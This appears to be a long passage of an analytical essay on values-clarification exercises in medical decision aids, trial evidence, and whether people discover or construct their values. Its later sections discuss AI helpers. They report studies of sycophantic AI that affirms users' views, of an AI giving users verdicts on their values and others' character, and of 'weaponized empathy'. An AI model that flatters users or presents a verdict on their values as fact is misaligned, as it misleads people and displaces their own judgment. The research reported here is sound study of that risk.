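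In the simplest exercise, Ruth lists the *pros and cons* of each treatment, marks how much each one matters to her and sees which list seems weightier. *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) found that 46% of the 61 exercises it reviewed were of this kind. *A targeted decision aid for the elderly* describes a variation in which people chose cards for or against bowel cancer screening and researchers added up the results. All 23 people who scored +5 or more wanted screening, and all eight who scored −3 or less did not. Of the 12 with scores in between, three wanted screening. High and low totals matched people's preferences well, but totals near zero would have been a poor guide.

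With *rating scales*, Ruth rates the importance of each consideration, say from 0 to 10, but she can give everything a 10. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 family-practice patients, who rated what would matter to them in end-of-life care. Living as long as possible and suffering as little as possible both had a median rating of 10, although seriously ill people may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Ranking avoids this problem because only one consideration can come first.

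*Adaptive conjoint analysis* works out what matters to Ruth from her reactions to imaginary treatments.

1. A program shows her two treatments side by side. One might have severe side effects and a high certainty of success, and the other almost no side effects and a low certainty of success.
2. She marks which she prefers and how strongly.
3. The program uses her answer to pick the next pair, looking for two treatments that she will find about equally attractive, since those reveal most about her trade-offs.
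4. After a dozen or so pairs, it estimates how much each feature contributed to her answers and shows her which ones counted most.

Ruth only has to react to whole treatments, rather than say how important side effects are in general. This may suit people who find it hard to put a number on a value.

*Multicriteria decision analysis* also calculates which real option best fits her answers. Suppose Ruth divides 100 points between the two things she cares about, giving 70 to certainty and 30 to an easy recovery. The program combines these weights with scores for each treatment, as in the earlier calculation for Mara. Surgery scores 9 out of 10 for certainty and 3 for recovery, a total of 7.2. Radiotherapy scores 6 and 8, a total of 6.6, so the program ranks surgery first. If she had divided her points equally, radiotherapy would have ranked first, with 7.0 to surgery's 6.0.

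The calculation is only as good as the list of considerations. If Ruth most wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding in May, and the program has no place to enter that, the result may be precise but irrelevant to her.

### What the trials found

In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) searched more than 30,000 records and found 33 articles on randomised trials of 43 methods for clarifying values. On average, the methods reduced the share of people who chose against their stated values by 4 percentage points. They reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect. Multicriteria analysis did best at matching choices to values, while no type of method was clearly best at reducing conflict. Open discussions with a clinician, which many doctors would regard as the ideal, had unimpressive results.

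Only a minority of the trials provided usable figures for these averages, 11 on congruence and 14 on conflict. Much of the evidence also came from fairly similar groups of people making imaginary decisions. The reviewers acknowledge that multicriteria analysis has a built-in advantage. The program shows Ruth that surgery fits her weights best, and the researchers then check whether she picks the treatment that fits her weights, so a match may only mean that she followed the program's recommendation.

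People can feel clearer about a decision without choosing more consistently with their values. *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?* (Witteman, Julien and colleagues, 2020) reports six online experiments in which nearly 6,700 Americans faced the same imaginary choice between treatments for colon cancer. Pros and cons lists and rating scales reduced people's decisional conflict but didn't make their choices more consistent with their values. Methods that used a mathematical model to show people which option fitted their values did make their choices more consistent, and also reduced conflict in the experiments that measured it.

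A trial about Ruth's own choice had the opposite result. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 Dutch-speaking adults who had had other cancers to imagine that they had early lung cancer. Some only read about the treatments, some also ranked six of their features, and some compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments in a conjoint exercise. The conjoint group felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted than the others. But the odds that their preferred treatment matched their most important value were more than twice as high as for people who had only read about the treatments.

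This evidence is limited because the researchers decided to measure congruence only after they had collected the data. They also identified people's most important value from the program's estimates in the conjoint group but from a ranking in everyone else, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. The lack of effect on conflict is uncertain too, because there was little conflict to remove. People who did no exercise averaged about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder* gives 25 as the score below which people are generally ready to act.

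The conjoint exercise also shifted people's treatment preferences by a little over one point out of ten. The paper's text describes a shift towards radiotherapy, but its average scores show a shift towards surgery.

The largest body of evidence is about whole decision aids rather than the exercises inside them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. People who used a decision aid were 75% more likely than those who had usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. They scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and about 8 points lower on indecision about their values, but did not regret their decisions any less.

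Comparing the 75% figure with Witteman's 4 percentage points is misleading, because the 75% is relative and includes the benefit of good information, whereas Witteman and colleagues looked only at what the exercise added. Only 21 of the 209 trials in Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* contributed to the 75% figure, which is why the reviewers call their confidence in it moderate. Together, the two reviews suggest that telling patients the facts clearly accounts for much of the benefit of decision aids.

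Decision aids can also change what people do. *Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening* (Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine randomised trials and found that using a decision aid roughly doubled the odds of being screened. The screening rate alone can't show whether more people learned that screening suited them or the tools made it look attractive.

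Developers have started to build decision aids around large language models. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes one that uses the preferences and medical data of young people with a form of arthritis to suggest up to two drug treatment plans. The researchers compared its plans with specialists' judgments and asked patients about the aid. This was a feasibility study, so it couldn't show whether patients end up with treatments that match their values better. Randomised trials of newer digital exercises are also on the way, though not all the exercises use AI. *Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* sets out a plan to test an eight-minute exercise in which people with advanced cancer pick the most and least important items from each of a series of short lists.

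A language model makes the measurement problem harder. When a multicriteria program recommends surgery, Ruth can check the sum behind the recommendation and see that a different split of her points would have led to radiotherapy. If a chatbot says that surgery fits what she told it, there may be no such sum to check.

### When the exercise changes the standard

Researchers measure congruence by comparing a person's choice with her stated values. If the exercise changed those values, congruence can go up without anyone making a better choice.

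Suppose 100 patients face Ruth's decision. Before any exercise, 50 would say certainty matters most and 50 would say an easy recovery does. In each group, 35 choose the treatment that matches their answer and 15 choose the other, so congruence is 70%.

Suppose the same patients then do an exercise that dwells on side effects. Nobody changes treatment, but the 15 people who had put certainty first and chosen radiotherapy now say that recovery matters most. Their choices now match their values, so congruence rises to 85%.

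A more forceful exercise could persuade all 100 patients that recovery matters most, then present radiotherapy as the best fit. If they all chose radiotherapy, congruence would be perfect.

| | No exercise | Exercise changes stated values only | Exercise changes values and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say recovery matters most | 50 | 65 | 100 |
| Choose radiotherapy | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Choice matches values stated at the end | 70 | 85 | 100 |
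| Choice matches values stated at the start | 70 | 70 | 50 |

The exercise with the perfect score did worst when measured against what patients said at the start. Some researchers ask people what matters to them before the exercise begins, which at least prevents the exercise from changing the standard used to judge it.

The earlier answers aren't always the right standard either. Some patients may have learned from the exercise that the side effects last longer than they thought, and changed their minds for a good reason. On the construction view, some may have had no priority to begin with and just given the first answer that came to mind. A trial would be more informative if it reported both matches and asked patients who changed their minds why they did.

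Trials show that exercises can change what people say matters to them. In a 1997 trial by Lerman and colleagues, included in a review by Witteman and colleagues, women with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer discussed whether to have a genetic test. Afterwards they gave more importance to the test's limitations and risks and less to its benefits, but were just as likely to intend to have it. If anyone had scored their congruence, the result could have depended on whether they stated their values before or after the discussion.

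The type of exercise also affects which values people report. Pignone and colleagues tested two exercises in 2013 with men who were considering prostate cancer screening. More men picked the risk of dying as the most important consideration after rating and ranking the considerations than after making a series of choices between imaginary tests. Neither exercise changed how many intended to be screened. A defender of the discovery view could say that one or both exercises measured the men's values badly, but a trial that used only one of them would have treated its answers as the standard.

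In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007) argued that researchers should deal with problems like these before recommending the exercises routinely. They agreed that a patient's values are central to a hard medical choice, but doubted that decision aids, as designed so far, could or should clarify those values. In *Are patient decision aids effective?*, Shaffer and Hulsey (2009) drew on this critique and on evidence that answers about values are often unstable. They warned that the exercises may "determine preferences — not discover them", which would make congruence a doubtful measure of a good decision.

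Shaffer and Hulsey raise another difficulty, which remains even if Ruth's values were settled all along. To say how much she would mind a hard recovery, she has to predict how she would feel, and people often predict this badly. Patients on dialysis, for instance, report a better quality of life than healthy people expect them to have. Ruth's choice could match her stated weights perfectly and still be based on a wrong prediction of how she would feel.

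They therefore want trials to measure health and quality of life too. In an early Cochrane review, only seven of 35 trials did so, and five of the seven found no difference. These measures would show whether a decision aid left people worse off, but they can't replace congruence. Ruth's two treatments have different kinds of benefit, and any single score for how well she is doing has to give a weight to each kind. Those weights are what she was trying to decide.

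### Whether patients should feel less torn

Nelson and colleagues were even more critical of the other measure. They called the aim of reducing decisional conflict "conceptually untenable" and wanted researchers to drop it.

Epstein and Peters (2009) explain in *Beyond Information* why less conflict isn't always better. Suppose Ruth arrives certain that she wants surgery, because she wants the cancer cut out and has never considered anything else. Her doctor describes radiotherapy, and she leaves more conflicted but with a better understanding of her choice. Epstein and Peters think doctors should help patients through this kind of temporary anxiety instead of treating it as a failure. By the same reasoning, an AI system that quickly relieved Mara's indecision about her job and her father wouldn't necessarily have helped her decide well.

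Distress is itself a harm, though. A 2018 trial led by a different Epstein, also in Witteman's review, tested discussions about patients' values with 99 people who had advanced gastrointestinal cancer. The discussions improved communication about future care but had no effect on decisional conflict and left people more distressed. Patients may differ on whether the better communication is worth the distress. Witteman and colleagues still recommend measuring decisional conflict, but because it matters in its own right, not as a substitute for congruence.

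Epstein and Peters, a doctor and a psychologist, also thought that doctors should admit that they help form patients' preferences. Even a doctor who says nothing about what Ruth should value can influence her by mentioning one treatment first, talking about survival instead of death, or changing their tone of voice. Epstein and Peters use the phrase "abandonment dressed as autonomy" to describe sending a patient home to think it over alone.

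Epstein and Peters suggested that doctors ask themselves whether they have described the options from more than one angle, and how their own feelings may have affected what the patient wants. They said doctors could also test how firm a preference is by gently introducing doubt, for example by mentioning that a 10% risk seems large to some people and small to others. No one had tested this advice when they offered it. They also admitted that doctors had no guidance from psychology or ethics on how to recognise a stable preference, or how to tell when they had helped a patient construct a preference well.

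### What defenders of the exercises reply

Angela Fagerlin co-wrote Nelson's critique and six years later led the review that found so many lists of pros and cons. In that review, she and her colleagues treat unstable preferences as a reason to offer help. They cite a study of men with early prostate cancer who had already discussed their treatment with two specialists. Within a few hours of using a decision aid, nearly all of them changed which considerations affected their decision. The reviewers argue that if patients are this unsettled, how a decision aid helps them work out their values matters even more.

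This is a good argument for helping people like Ruth, but it doesn't make congruence a good measure of whether the help worked. The less settled the men were beforehand, the more the decision aid may have shaped their answers afterwards.

A second reply is that general values are steadier than specific preferences, which is in line with *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*. If so, congruence could still be meaningful. Ruth may have valued her independence for forty years, and a treatment that needlessly took it away would be a poor match whatever she said in the exercise. But most exercises ask about specifics such as side effects and recovery time, and multicriteria analysis needs exact weights for them. Experiments have found these answers the easiest to shift. Congruence is therefore more convincing as a way to catch a plain mismatch than as a way to choose between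 two treatments that both fit the patient's general values fairly well.

Witteman and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They note that researchers disagree about how to measure what matters to people, and even about whether it can be measured. They also want studies of whether measuring congruence itself biases decisions. In their 2020 experiments, they assumed that people's values were valid and stable while the experiment lasted. That is easier to accept for a few minutes online than for the weeks a patient might take to decide.

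The Cochrane review found no difference in later regret between people who used decision aids and people who didn't. This is mildly discouraging for the discovery view, since people who have found what they really value ought to regret their choices less. But it is weak evidence, because people tend to grow into their choices with or without a decision aid, and regret may take time to appear. In a trial mentioned in Witteman's review, an exercise reduced regret, but only after a year.

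### Interpretive and deliberative doctors

Medical ethicists also disagree about whether people find their values or make them. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel describe four kinds of doctor, who differ partly in what they assume about patients' values.

The *paternalistic* doctor uses a general standard of what is good for patients and encourages Ruth to accept it. The *informative* doctor assumes that Ruth knows her own values and lacks only the facts. Neither helps much if she has the facts and still can't decide.

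The *interpretive* doctor assumes that Ruth's values are unclear to her or in conflict, and helps her work out what they are. He might point out that whenever she talks about surgery, she comes back to her fear of depending on her daughter. He doesn't judge whether that fear should count for so much. She decides whether he has understood her, and he helps her see which treatment fits her values.

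The *deliberative* doctor discusses which values Ruth *ought* to act on, at least where her health is concerned. He might tell her that greater certainty seems to him worth a few difficult weeks, explain why, and ask what she thinks. He may try to persuade her but not pressure her. The Emanuels generally prefer this doctor because they think autonomy involves examining your values and being willing to revise them, as well as acting on the ones you have.

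Both approaches have typical failures. A busy interpretive doctor may present his own values as Ruth's, and she may accept them if she is frightened. With a deliberative doctor, Ruth can at least see that the opinion is his. But she came for treatment, not for a discussion of how to live, and another doctor might argue just as sincerely for the opposite priority.

The interpretive doctor is close to the discovery view, and the deliberative doctor to the construction view, but neither match is exact. An interpretive doctor can help shape a vague concern by finding words for it, as Charles Taylor would expect. The deliberative doctor also believes that some health-related values are worthier than others, which the construction view doesn't require. Someone could hold that Ruth has no priority yet and has to settle on one, without thinking that her doctor should argue for either.

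Most decision aids don't fully do the job of either the informative or the interpretive doctor. Multicriteria analysis is closest to the informative doctor, since it takes Ruth's weights as given and calculates what follows from them. A conjoint exercise helps a little with interpretation by showing her which features her answers depended on. Neither method provides a way to ask her why she gave certainty 70 points or to notice that she hesitated.

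## What a helper can truthfully say about someone's values

Unlike those exercises, a chatbot can ask Mara why she gave an answer, come back to a point she skipped, and tell her what the conversation seems to show about her. Telling her this raises a question of honesty, because the same sentence about her values can be true on one view and false on another.

### Four things an AI might tell Mara

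Suppose Mara has talked with an AI system for an hour about the job and her father. The system might then give her a *report* of what she said, an *inference* from what she has done, a *verdict* on what she values, or an *invitation* to decide.

| What the AI tells her | If she already has a priority | If she has no priority yet | If her values are partly settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report: "You mentioned your father six times" | True if the count is right | True if the count is right | True if the count is right |
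| Inference: "Your choices suggest closeness matters more" | Reasonable if the evidence is good | May look reasonable, but the conclusion is false | Reasonable about limits, not about an exact ranking |
| Verdict: "Deep down you value family most" | True or false | False | False, unless everything she could endorse puts family first |
| Invitation: "You could decide to be someone who stays" | Misleading if it suggests her priority is open | True | True if staying fits what is already settled |

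Mara can check the report by scrolling up, but a correct count can still mislead her. Perhaps she mentioned her job nine times, or brought up her father mostly because the AI kept asking about him. Telling her the number implies that it means something. A counsellor can steer a client the same way by repeating only some of what they say. The AI could avoid most of this by giving the counts for both her job and her father, and adding that it had asked about her father first.

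Mara turned down two transfers, which makes it somewhat more likely that closeness matters more to her. It can be reasonable for the AI to say so, even if she had other reasons. But the AI would also be assuming that she has a priority for her choices to reveal. If it has no grounds for that assumption, it would be more honest to ask why she turned the transfers down.

A verdict such as "Deep down you value family most" is a much stronger claim. It is true only if Mara already has a settled priority and that priority is her family. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that she has a settled priority and, if she does, 80% likely that it is her family. The verdict is then only 56% likely to be true, although it sounds certain.

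If Mara has settled nothing, the verdict is false, and her agreement doesn't make it true. If a friend tells an undecided voter, "You've already decided to vote Green," the friend is wrong even if the voter says yes, decides at that moment, and later votes Green. Similarly, Mara's agreement might put her father first from now on, but it wouldn't mean that he already came first. It is also weak evidence that he did, since people in the choice blindness experiment argued for opinions they had never expressed. Some philosophers would say that a claim about an unsettled matter is neither true nor false, but the AI still couldn't honestly assert it.

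If her values are partly settled, the verdict fits some of the weights she could endorse but not others. A narrower claim, such as "You couldn't bear to see your father only at Christmas," might be plainly true.

The invitation doesn't describe what Mara values now, but it implies that the question is open, which may mislead her if it's already settled. An invitation can also falsely imply that she has a choice, since she can't simply decide to stop caring about her father.

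An AI will rarely know which of these situations Mara is in, and it can tell her that. It can say, "You may have put your father first for a long time, or you may not have settled this yet." This is less satisfying than a definite answer, but it is honest whichever view is right about her.

### Descriptions that make themselves true

So far, whether a description of Mara was true has depended on what she was like before she heard it. But people sometimes change to fit how others describe them.

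Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to teach fifth graders not to litter. One group heard repeatedly that they were neat and tidy people, another heard that they should be, and a third heard neither. Telling children they were tidy worked considerably better than telling them they should be.

Cass (2014), in a short summary of the experiment, adds that each group was a single class and that the lessons lasted eight days. Before the lessons, only 15% of the children in the class later told it was tidy put a piece of waste paper in the bin when asked. Two weeks after the lessons, that class was still doing better, while the class whose teacher had urged tidiness had fallen slightly below the class that had heard neither message. With only one class in each group, the teachers or the children could account for some of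 the difference. In a second study, of younger children learning mathematics, telling them that they had the ability or the motivation to do well also helped more than urging them, although rewarding them for solving problems worked well too.

Judging by the waste paper, most of the class weren't tidy when they were first told "you are tidy", but they became tidier because they believed it. Miller and colleagues suggest that urging people to be tidy often fails because it implies that they aren't, whereas calling them tidy "disguises persuasive intent". The disguise makes the method dishonest, because a child can argue with "you should be tidy" but probably won't realise that "you are tidy" is also meant to change her. The method is still dishonest if she later becomes tidy, because she was led to believe that she already was.

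Adults respond to labels too, even when nobody states them. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, ran four studies of ads that companies target at people based on their online behavior. *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (Ohio State University, 2016) describes one in which 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw an ad for an invented restaurant with "sophisticated" food. All the students saw the same ad, but the researchers told some of them that their browsing had prompted it. Those students were more likely to think the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes, and to say they would buy a discount voucher. Students who believed the advertiser had picked them by age and gender were no more likely to say they would buy one than students who heard nothing about targeting.

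In another of the experiments, an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product made people see themselves as greener, and they were then more likely to donate to an environmental cause. In The Conversation, the researchers compare this with an older finding that people who had just given to charity were more likely to give again if someone called them charitable.

But the labels had to be plausible. Advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people who weren't interested in the outdoors. We would expect this if people's views of themselves are partly settled, so that a label can tip them towards a description that already partly fits. An AI probably couldn't convince Mara that she is indifferent to her father. But "You're a devoted daughter" and "You're an ambitious person" are both plausible descriptions of her, and she is trying to decide which should guide her, so she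 is easiest to influence on the question she has asked.

### Descriptions drawn from someone's own words

Targeted advertisements seem to work as labels because people think the advertiser has learned something about them. An AI that has read months of Mara's messages has much better grounds than an advertiser for claiming to know her.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people in their twenties to chat with an AI companion about their daily lives, typically for a few weeks. The AI then predicted each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. Its predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Participants also saw two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the AI's predictions, without knowing which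 was which. Five of the 20 preferred the one based on the AI's predictions. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

The five may have preferred the AI's chart because it captured something they had missed about themselves, as a defender of the discovery view could say, or because they found it more flattering. Their preference doesn't show which explanation is right. If people do adopt such descriptions, consistent errors are worse than random ones. An AI that overestimates everyone's independence could make many people slightly more independent, and its descriptions would then seem more accurate than they were when it made them. Yun and colleagues worry about "weaponized empathy", in which an AI uses its apparent understanding of people to deceive them.

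People don't accept everything an AI writes about them. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about something stressful. An AI then rewrote each account in the first person to make it more constructive. On five-point scales, people rated the new version 0.61 points closer to the person they wanted to be, but 1.29 points less true to the person they were. Their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points. One participant edited the sentence "I commit to embrace my unique identity and values" because they didn't feel confident enough to say it out loud.

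The study had no comparison group, and people had their own version fresh in their minds, which must have made the differences easier to spot. Still, most could tell a description of who they were from a description of who they hoped to be. Some found the second kind useful. One said reading it aloud sounded like "me affirming those things", but another said the positive tone made "my dark side seem even darker".

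### Describing someone as the person they want to be

In *Personal Ideals as Metaphors*, Riggle considers an art student who whispers "I am an artist" to herself and carries on working. She knows, or at least suspects, that she isn't one yet. Riggle asks why we don't worry about her, when we would worry about a dishevelled man who claimed to be king.

The philosopher J. David Velleman answers that she is playing a kind of make-believe. She acts the part of an artist, and if all goes well she becomes one. But she has to ignore some of her real commitments to keep up the pretence, so she will be somewhat irrational until it comes true.

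Riggle suggests that the student is using a metaphor instead. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he doesn't believe or even pretend that she is a ball of gas. He is still thinking of the real Juliet, and he sees some things about her more vividly. Similarly, "I am an artist" draws the student's attention to the ways she is already like an artist, which makes becoming one seem possible. The metaphor works only if it is apt. Riggle thinks that someone hopelessly clumsy can reasonably join a softball team, but that it would be unfitting for them to adopt the ideal of being an excellent athlete.

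Suppose Mara tells herself, "I'm someone who stays." On Velleman's account, she would have to put the job out of her mind, which is a bad way to make this decision. On Riggle's account, she can admit how much she wants the job while noticing that she already drops in on her father most weeks and once spent an afternoon fixing his fence.

An inaccurate self-description can therefore be honest if the person uses it to express an aim and something real about her supports it. A child who tells herself "I'm a tidy person" as she picks up her coat isn't deceiving anyone. But Riggle is writing about what people tell themselves. When someone else gives the description, the listener may not know that it is an aim. The teachers in Miller's experiment, for example, presented tidiness to the children as a fact about them.

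An AI could make the difference clear by telling Mara, "You could see yourself as someone who stays. You already visit him most weeks." The first sentence offers her an aim, and the second makes a claim she can check. Telling her "You're someone who stays" when she hasn't decided anything would be honest only if they both understood it as a way of trying out the idea.

Riggle also considers whether people who notice that they already resemble their ideal might become complacent. He thinks they will usually notice the differences too. They seem less likely to notice the differences if an AI mentions only the similarities.

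### When an AI hands back the first answer

Suppose Mara says in her first message that her father probably matters more to her than the job. An hour later, a sycophantic AI might tell her that family is her true priority and quote that message as evidence, but this would only tell her what she typed first.

Researchers usually define sycophancy as agreeing with users even when agreement isn't warranted. That definition is hard to apply to Mara if there is no fact yet for the AI to be right about. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead defines it as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning, which an AI can do whether or not the user's values are settled.

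*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how affirmation could mislead even a perfectly rational person. She forms a hypothesis from the little evidence she has and shares it with an AI. The AI gives her examples chosen to fit the hypothesis, but she assumes they are a fair sample. Each example tends to make her more confident, but she gets no closer to the truth, averaged over all the hypotheses she might have started with.

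A simplified calculation shows how this could affect Mara. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that her father comes first and 40% likely that her job does. The AI reminds her only of things that fit whatever she says, but she assumes each reminder is twice as likely to come up if her answer is right as if it is wrong. Three reminders would then raise her confidence in "my father" from 60% to about 92% if she starts with that answer, or her confidence in "my job" from 40% to about 84% if she starts with that one.

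Batista and Griffiths tested their idea with 557 people, who tried to guess the rule behind sequences of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. A chatbot then supplied more sequences. When these came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the chatbot was GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which sequences to give, only 5.9% did. People using a chatbot told to confirm their guesses did about as badly (8.4%), and both chatbots inflated people's confidence by about the same amount.

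The game had a right answer, so it resembles Mara's situation if the discovery view is right. If she has no priority yet, reminders can't lead her away from the correct one. But they can lead her to adopt whichever answer she gave first while believing she has discovered it.

Sycophancy also affects how people judge their own behaviour. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. If Mara's sister were angry with her for thinking of leaving, a sycophantic AI might make Mara less likely to ring her.

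An experiment about political opinions had a different result. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When the researchers gave the model no position to defend, it was sycophantic in 98% of conversations. Sycophancy made no detectable difference to how much people's opinions changed, but people who encountered it felt the AI agreed with them more and found it more persuasive. The comparison is weak because the researchers didn't control which conversations were sycophantic, and very few were not.

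Even so, people who talked to the model with no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, compared with people who only recorded their own views. Mara could likewise feel that an AI had agreed with her throughout and still end up with a different opinion.

She may find it hard to tell which of these has happened. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) quotes a user of an AI companion who had become more confident but couldn't say whether this came from working through psychological problems or from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give".

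### Value judgments in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to look for related problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in December 2025. One risk they measured is that people hand their value judgments over to the AI, so that its values may replace their own. Their scale runs from safe cases, in which the AI helps someone clarify what matters to them, to severe ones, in which a user might say, "I only trust your ethical guidance."

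Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. Milder cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The researchers then examined nearly 7,900 conversations that posed a moderate or severe risk to users' value judgments. Claude most often passed judgment on someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also often told people what to do instead of helping them work out what they valued. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

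Users also seem to have liked these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters because developers use ratings to train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which scores possible answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. On 360 invented prompts, it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged answers that took over the user's judgment.

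Sharma and colleagues lean towards the discovery view. They treat values as "something that each person must discover for themselves", and they call a value judgment distorted when it isn't authentic to the person's own values. If Mara has no priority yet, a judgment about which comes first can't be inauthentic in that sense. Telling her that family comes first would still be a problem, because the AI would be stating as fact something that is hers to decide.

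In the December conversations, the researchers found no case in which someone's value judgments had demonstrably become distorted, but in about one conversation in 5,500 they found people who regretted their actions. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then said things like "it wasn't me". These users apparently had some sense of themselves to compare the messages with, as we would expect on the discovery view.

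Finding no distorted value judgments is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers could detect them only if someone expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation. They warn that people may never return to complain, or may not notice what has happened. On the construction view, there might be nothing to notice, since people's values come to fit their choices.

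## Whether a helper can stay neutral

People may not notice that a conversation has changed their values, so staying neutral is an obvious precaution for a helper. Withholding recommendations isn't enough to make a helper neutral, so we need to know what neutrality is supposed to protect.

### What neutrality means on each view

On the discovery view, a neutral conversation is like a good measurement. A cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea, but the tea had a temperature beforehand, and a smaller thermometer would give a reading closer to it. If Mara's weight on her career was 0.55 before the conversation, a neutral helper lets her see this without changing it. A helper who leaves her at 0.45 has changed it by 0.10, even if nobody can tell.

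If the construction view is right and Mara had no weight beforehand for the helper to leave undisturbed, neutrality has to concern how the helper treats her and her options. It could mean fairness, where the helper describes moving as fully and sympathetically as staying. It could also mean disclosure, where the helper tells her it chose to ask about her father first, or control, where she chooses what to discuss and when to stop.

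None of these ensures that the helper has no effect. A helper could be fair to both moving and staying but never mention that Mara's father might move with her. Disclosure may not help much either. Rahman and colleagues cite research on biased AI writing assistants in which most people were unaware of the influence and warnings didn't reduce it. Even if Mara herself chooses to begin with her father, that order may still bring her reasons for staying to mind first.

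If her values are partly settled, the helper should leave the settled part alone and be fair about the rest. Once she has said she couldn't bear to see her father only at Christmas, the helper doesn't need to give equal time to a plan that would mean that.

### Carl Rogers and selective warmth

In the 1940s the psychologist Carl Rogers developed *nondirective* counselling, an early attempt at neutrality in which the counsellor gives no advice. The counsellor listens, accepts what the client says and restates it to check that he has understood. Rogers thought that people treated this way would find their own direction, which puts him close to the discovery view.

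Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, tested in 1966 whether Rogers responded to everything a client said in the same way. He took excerpts from one long, successful course of therapy and had psychologists rate them. Of nine kinds of client behaviour, Rogers responded selectively to five. For example, he was warmer or more empathic when the client showed insight or spoke in a style like Rogers's. Four of those five changed during the therapy, while three of the four he treated evenly did not.

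This evidence comes from one client, with no comparison group. Clients in successful therapy tend to gain insight anyway, and it may be easier to respond warmly to someone who is making sense. But small signs of approval can change what people say. In 1955 Joel Greenspoon asked students to say any words that came to mind, and when he murmured "mm-hmm" after every plural noun, they began to say more plurals.

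Rogers presumably didn't mean to reward anything, so good intentions don't guarantee neutrality. A helper might say "That sounds really important" whenever Mara mentions her father, and "I see" whenever she mentions work. The helper hasn't recommended anything, but Mara may still talk more and more about her father, and then take this as a sign of what matters to her.

### Counsellors who choose a direction

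Motivational interviewing grew partly out of Rogers's work, but its practitioners don't claim to be neutral. William Miller described it in 1983, after working with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. The counsellor asks questions such as "What worries you about your drinking?" so that the client, rather than the counsellor, gives the reasons to drink less. When the client says that he missed his son's match because of drinking, the counsellor asks him to say more. Counsellors call a client's statements in favour of change *change talk*.

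Counsellors can have a large effect on how much change talk they hear. In a 2010 experiment, Lisa Hagen Glynn and Theresa Moyers had clinicians alternate within a single session between evoking change talk and analysing when and why the client drank. Clients produced more change talk when clinicians tried to evoke it, so someone who read only those parts of the transcript might have overestimated how determined the client was to change.

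This method requires the counsellor to have decided which option the client should choose. That is easy to defend if drinking is destroying the client's liver, but nobody is entitled to make that decision for Mara. In a 2015 review, Miller and Gary Rose recommended a different exercise, *decisional balance*, when the counsellor doesn't want to influence the choice. The client explores the advantages and disadvantages of each option equally thoroughly. A counsellor might use it with someone who is wondering whether to donate a kidney.

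Miller and Rose also found that the balanced exercise tended to weaken commitment to change among people who were still ambivalent. A drinker who spends half the session explaining what he likes about drinking may talk himself into carrying on. A defender of the discovery view could say that the drinker only learned how weak his commitment to change already was. If that is wrong, giving both sides equal time favoured continuing to drink.

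The research was mostly about habits such as drinking and smoking, so it may not apply to a job offer. If it does, a perfectly balanced conversation could still make Mara more likely to stay. Even if it only kept her undecided, she would end up staying, because the employer would eventually hire someone else.

### Neutral teachers

American schools tried a kind of neutrality on a much larger scale. In *Values and Teaching* (1966), Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon told teachers to stop passing on values and help pupils clarify their own. The movement became known as *values clarification*, though its aim was much broader than that of the exercises in medical decision aids. Teachers asked questions such as "Did you consider any alternatives?" Pupils ranked things by importance or voted on personal questions by a show of hands.

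The founders counted something as a pupil's value only if she had chosen it freely, from alternatives, after thinking about the consequences. She also had to be happy with it, be willing to affirm it in public, and act on it repeatedly. This definition is close to the construction view, because something a pupil has never chosen doesn't count as her value yet, however much she cares about it.

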